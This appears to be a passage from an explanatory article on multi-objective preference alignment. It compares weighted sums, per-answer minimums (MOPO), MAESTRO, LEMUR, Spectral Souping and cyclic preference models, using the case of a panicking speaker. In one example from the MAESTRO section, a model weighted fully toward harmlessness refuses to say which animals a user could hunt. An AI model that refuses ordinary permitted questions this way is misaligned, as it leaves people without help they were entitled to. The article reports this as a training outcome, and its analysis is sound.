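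The penalty that keeps a trained model close to its original version reduces the effect. Suppose the original model was equally likely to write each response and the weights are equal. With β = 1, the trained model writes the plan 42% of the time and pure comfort 42%, but writes the mixed response this person wants only 16% of the time.

A policy that alternates between the plan and pure comfort averages 5 on both objectives, compared with 4 for the mixed response, so always giving the mixed response isn't Pareto-optimal when policies are judged by averages. But the speaker has one presentation tomorrow, and the alternating policy fails them whichever response it gives, because the plan leaves them panicking and comfort leaves them unprepared.

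Whether alternating scores higher than the mixed response depends on the order of the calculation. Suppose the person is only as satisfied with an answer as its lower score. If the system averages each objective across answers and then takes the lower average, alternating gets 5 and the mixed response gets 4. If it takes the lower score of each answer and then averages, alternating gets 1 and the mixed response still gets 4. A developer who wants every answer to be acceptable has to take each answer's lower score before averaging.

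Merging parameters, as Jang and colleagues do, differs from alternating because the merged model writes new responses. A new response might score 6 on both objectives, or 3 on both.

### Setting a minimum

A person who wants both criteria met can instead set a minimum for one of them. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces MOPO, which maximises a primary objective while keeping the other objectives above adjustable lower bounds. If the speaker wants as much advice as possible with at least 4 points of reassurance, that minimum rules out the plan, and the mixed response beats pure comfort.

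This depends on the minimum applying to every answer. Constraints in reinforcement learning often limit only an average. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025), a thesis that includes MOPO, defines constraints on long-run averages in one of its main settings. If reassurance only has to average 4, the best policy gives the plan 62.5% of the time and pure comfort the rest. This raises the average advice score to 6, but the speaker never gets both advice and comfort in the same answer.

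On synthetic problems, MOPO accurately recovered the Pareto-optimal trade-offs, and on real datasets it matched or beat other methods. These tests show that it can handle several objectives at once, but they do not show that it satisfies individual users.

A collector who uses minimums needs to ask users what they would accept as well as what they prefer. Few people could say how many points of reassurance they need, but most could mark each response in a candidate set as acceptable or not. The speaker would reject both the plan and pure comfort, which shows a need for some of each that a weight for each objective can't express.

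### Training on the weights that a model serves worst

Other recent work keeps the weighted sum but aims to suit a wider range of users. Lee and colleagues train a single model that takes the weights in its prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Earlier methods of this kind draw the weights for training from a fixed distribution, but the best distribution depends on the objectives. Training mainly on balanced weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness but badly for humour and helpfulness.

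MAESTRO, the method Lee and colleagues propose, alternates between shifting the distribution towards weights for which the model currently earns the lowest weighted reward and training the model on weights from the new distribution.

The researchers tested MAESTRO with Llama 2 7B on prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. For harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO's lowest reward across different weightings of the two objectives was 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the best competing method. For humour and helpfulness, the figures were 1.08 and 0.67. On a summarisation task where the objectives barely conflicted, three of the four competing methods scored slightly higher than MAESTRO on this measure. MAESTRO took 9 GPU hours to train, compared with 19 for merging single-objective models and 102 for training a separate model for each of eleven weightings.

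In one example, a user asked which animals they could hunt for fun. The model listed some animals when harmlessness had no weight, also mentioned laws and licences when the weights were equal, and refused to answer when all the weight was on harmlessness.

Reward models scored these responses, so the study doesn't show whether users would recognise their own priorities in them. MAESTRO also still maximises a weighted sum, so training on more weights doesn't solve the panicking speaker's problem.

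### Learning the objectives and weights from choices

MAESTRO needs a reward model for each objective. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) learn reward models from comparisons by several teachers, keeping a separate model for each teacher. They tested the method on control tasks, such as landing a simulated spacecraft and closing a drawer with a robot arm. It came closer than competing methods to matching a version given the true rewards.

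Each teacher's judgement combines several hidden rewards, and a comparison gives information about only one combination of them. The program therefore has each teacher judge some pairs under slightly different priorities. A simulated teacher can do this easily, but a person might struggle to choose a response as if warmth mattered a little more to them than it does.

A developer could treat one person's choices at work and at home as coming from two teachers, although Adikari and colleagues didn't test this. The method would then learn two reward models and train a set of policies that balance them differently. Every choice would need a label saying whether the person made it at work or at home. Adikari and colleagues define the best policies as those that are optimal under some set of weights, so a system could fully meet their standard without ever offering tips with a kind word.

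*Spectral Souping* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons to learn how to mix specialised models for each user. It can combine the models' outputs instead of their parameters. For each possible next token, it starts with the original model's score and adds the change each specialised model would make, multiplied by the user's weight for that model. It estimates these weights by logistic regression, as Barreto and colleagues do.

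The researchers tested the method on five new users in each of three domains. They measured its performance as a percentage of what a model trained specifically for each user achieved.

| Domain | Specialised models | Performance | Number below which performance dropped sharply |
|---|---|---|---|
| General prompts from UltraFeedback | 30 | 83% | 7 |
| Prompts for generating images | 32 | 88% | 5 |
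| Sleep coaching | 15 | 72% | 13 |

Spectral Souping beat Personalized Soups in these tests, even after the researchers tuned the weights that Personalized Soups used. The last column suggests that a few specialised models can be enough when tastes vary in only a few ways, but sleep coaching needed almost all of the models. The tests used only simulated users, and the method assumes that a user's taste is a weighted sum, so the results don't show how well it would handle someone whose preferences include a minimum standard or form a cycle.

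### Models that allow cycles

A developer can also drop the assumption that one score per response explains every choice. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on the General Preference Model, which represents each response as a list of numbers and calculates a score for each pair of responses. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the score, but the scores don't have to agree with any ranking.

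In the simplest version, X, Y and Z are points spaced evenly around a circle. The score for a pair is the sine of the angle between them, measured in one direction. Each response is 120 degrees from the next, which gives a score of 0.87. The model then predicts that the person will choose X over Y about 70% of the time, and likewise Y over Z and Z over X. Multiplying the scores by a number greater than 1 raises these probabilities.

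Huang and colleagues prove that this model can't always represent a complicated cycle together with a response that beats everything in it. Their hybrid model adds an ordinary Bradley-Terry score, which can place that response above the rest:

pair score = (r(A) − r(B)) + cyclic score for A and B

On artificial data in which three responses formed a cycle and a fourth beat them all, the hybrid learned both patterns faster and more accurately than the General Preference Model did. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, it scored 57.6% with a small Gemma model, compared with 55.9% for Bradley-Terry. With a larger Llama model, the scores were 71.0% and 70.1%. These gains are small, and the benchmark doesn't test whether the model can represent one person's cyclic preferences.

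A model that correctly predicts a cycle still doesn't determine which response to show. Huang and colleagues train the language model towards a mixture of responses that no alternative beats more than half the time. For X, Y and Z, this means producing each a third of the time, but the person would still prefer one of the others to whichever appears. Because pairwise comparisons don't produce a winner, the system could instead show all three together, and the person would have to decide some other way.

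### Naming the objectives and setting the weights

In *Personalized Soups*, the researchers chose the objectives, so users can't use the weights to ask for anything else, such as cited sources. PReF's base functions have the same limit. Jang and colleagues let users write new preferences, but the developer then has to collect labels and train another model for each one. Developers may also want to keep control of some objectives. Users who control the weight on harmlessness could set it to 0%, so a minimum that only the developer can change may be safer.

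An objective's name can also mislead. Lee and colleagues measured humour with a classifier and instructed the model to be brief and casual, ask quick clarifying questions or add playful asides. A user who asks for 80% humour may therefore get short answers and questions when they wanted jokes.

What a percentage means also depends on how the objectives are scored. If advice scores range from 0 to 100 and reassurance scores from 0 to 10, equal weights mostly reward advice. MAESTRO avoids this problem when choosing which weights to train with, because it compares how responses rank on each objective. But it trains the language model on the raw scores, so the effect of a 50% humour weight still depends on the classifier's scale. Users may find it easier to try several policies and keep the one they like, which is how Adikari and colleagues expect people to use LEMUR.

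Inferring weights from comparisons avoids asking for percentages, but it can fail badly when the person isn't using a weighted sum. Suppose the panicking speaker chooses tips with a kind word over both the plan and pure comfort. Only negative weights can explain both choices. With a weight of −1 on each objective, the tips with a kind word score −8 and the other two responses score −10. A method such as PReF, which allows negative weights, could infer that the speaker dislikes both advice and reassurance, and then select a response with even less of each. If the weights must be positive and add up to 1, the best fit is equal weights, which give each of the speaker's choices a probability of only 27%.

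When priorities depend on the situation, the system can store several sets of weights and ask the user which set applies. Preference Orchestrator, a method Lee and colleagues mention, instead predicts suitable weights from each prompt. The user then doesn't have to answer a question, but the situation may not be clear from the prompt, as with the medical question in Li and colleagues' example.

Some people can't rank the options even when they know the situation. Someone writing to a bereaved friend may not be able to say whether honesty or comfort matters more. If the system offers an honest draft and a comforting one, a "no preference" button would misrepresent this person, because it would record the drafts as equally good. To tell the two cases apart, the system can slightly improve one draft. Someone who found the drafts equally good should now prefer the improved one, but someone who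 can't weigh honesty against comfort may still be unable to choose. The system can then show both drafts and let the person decide for this letter, without using the choice to set their weights for the next one.
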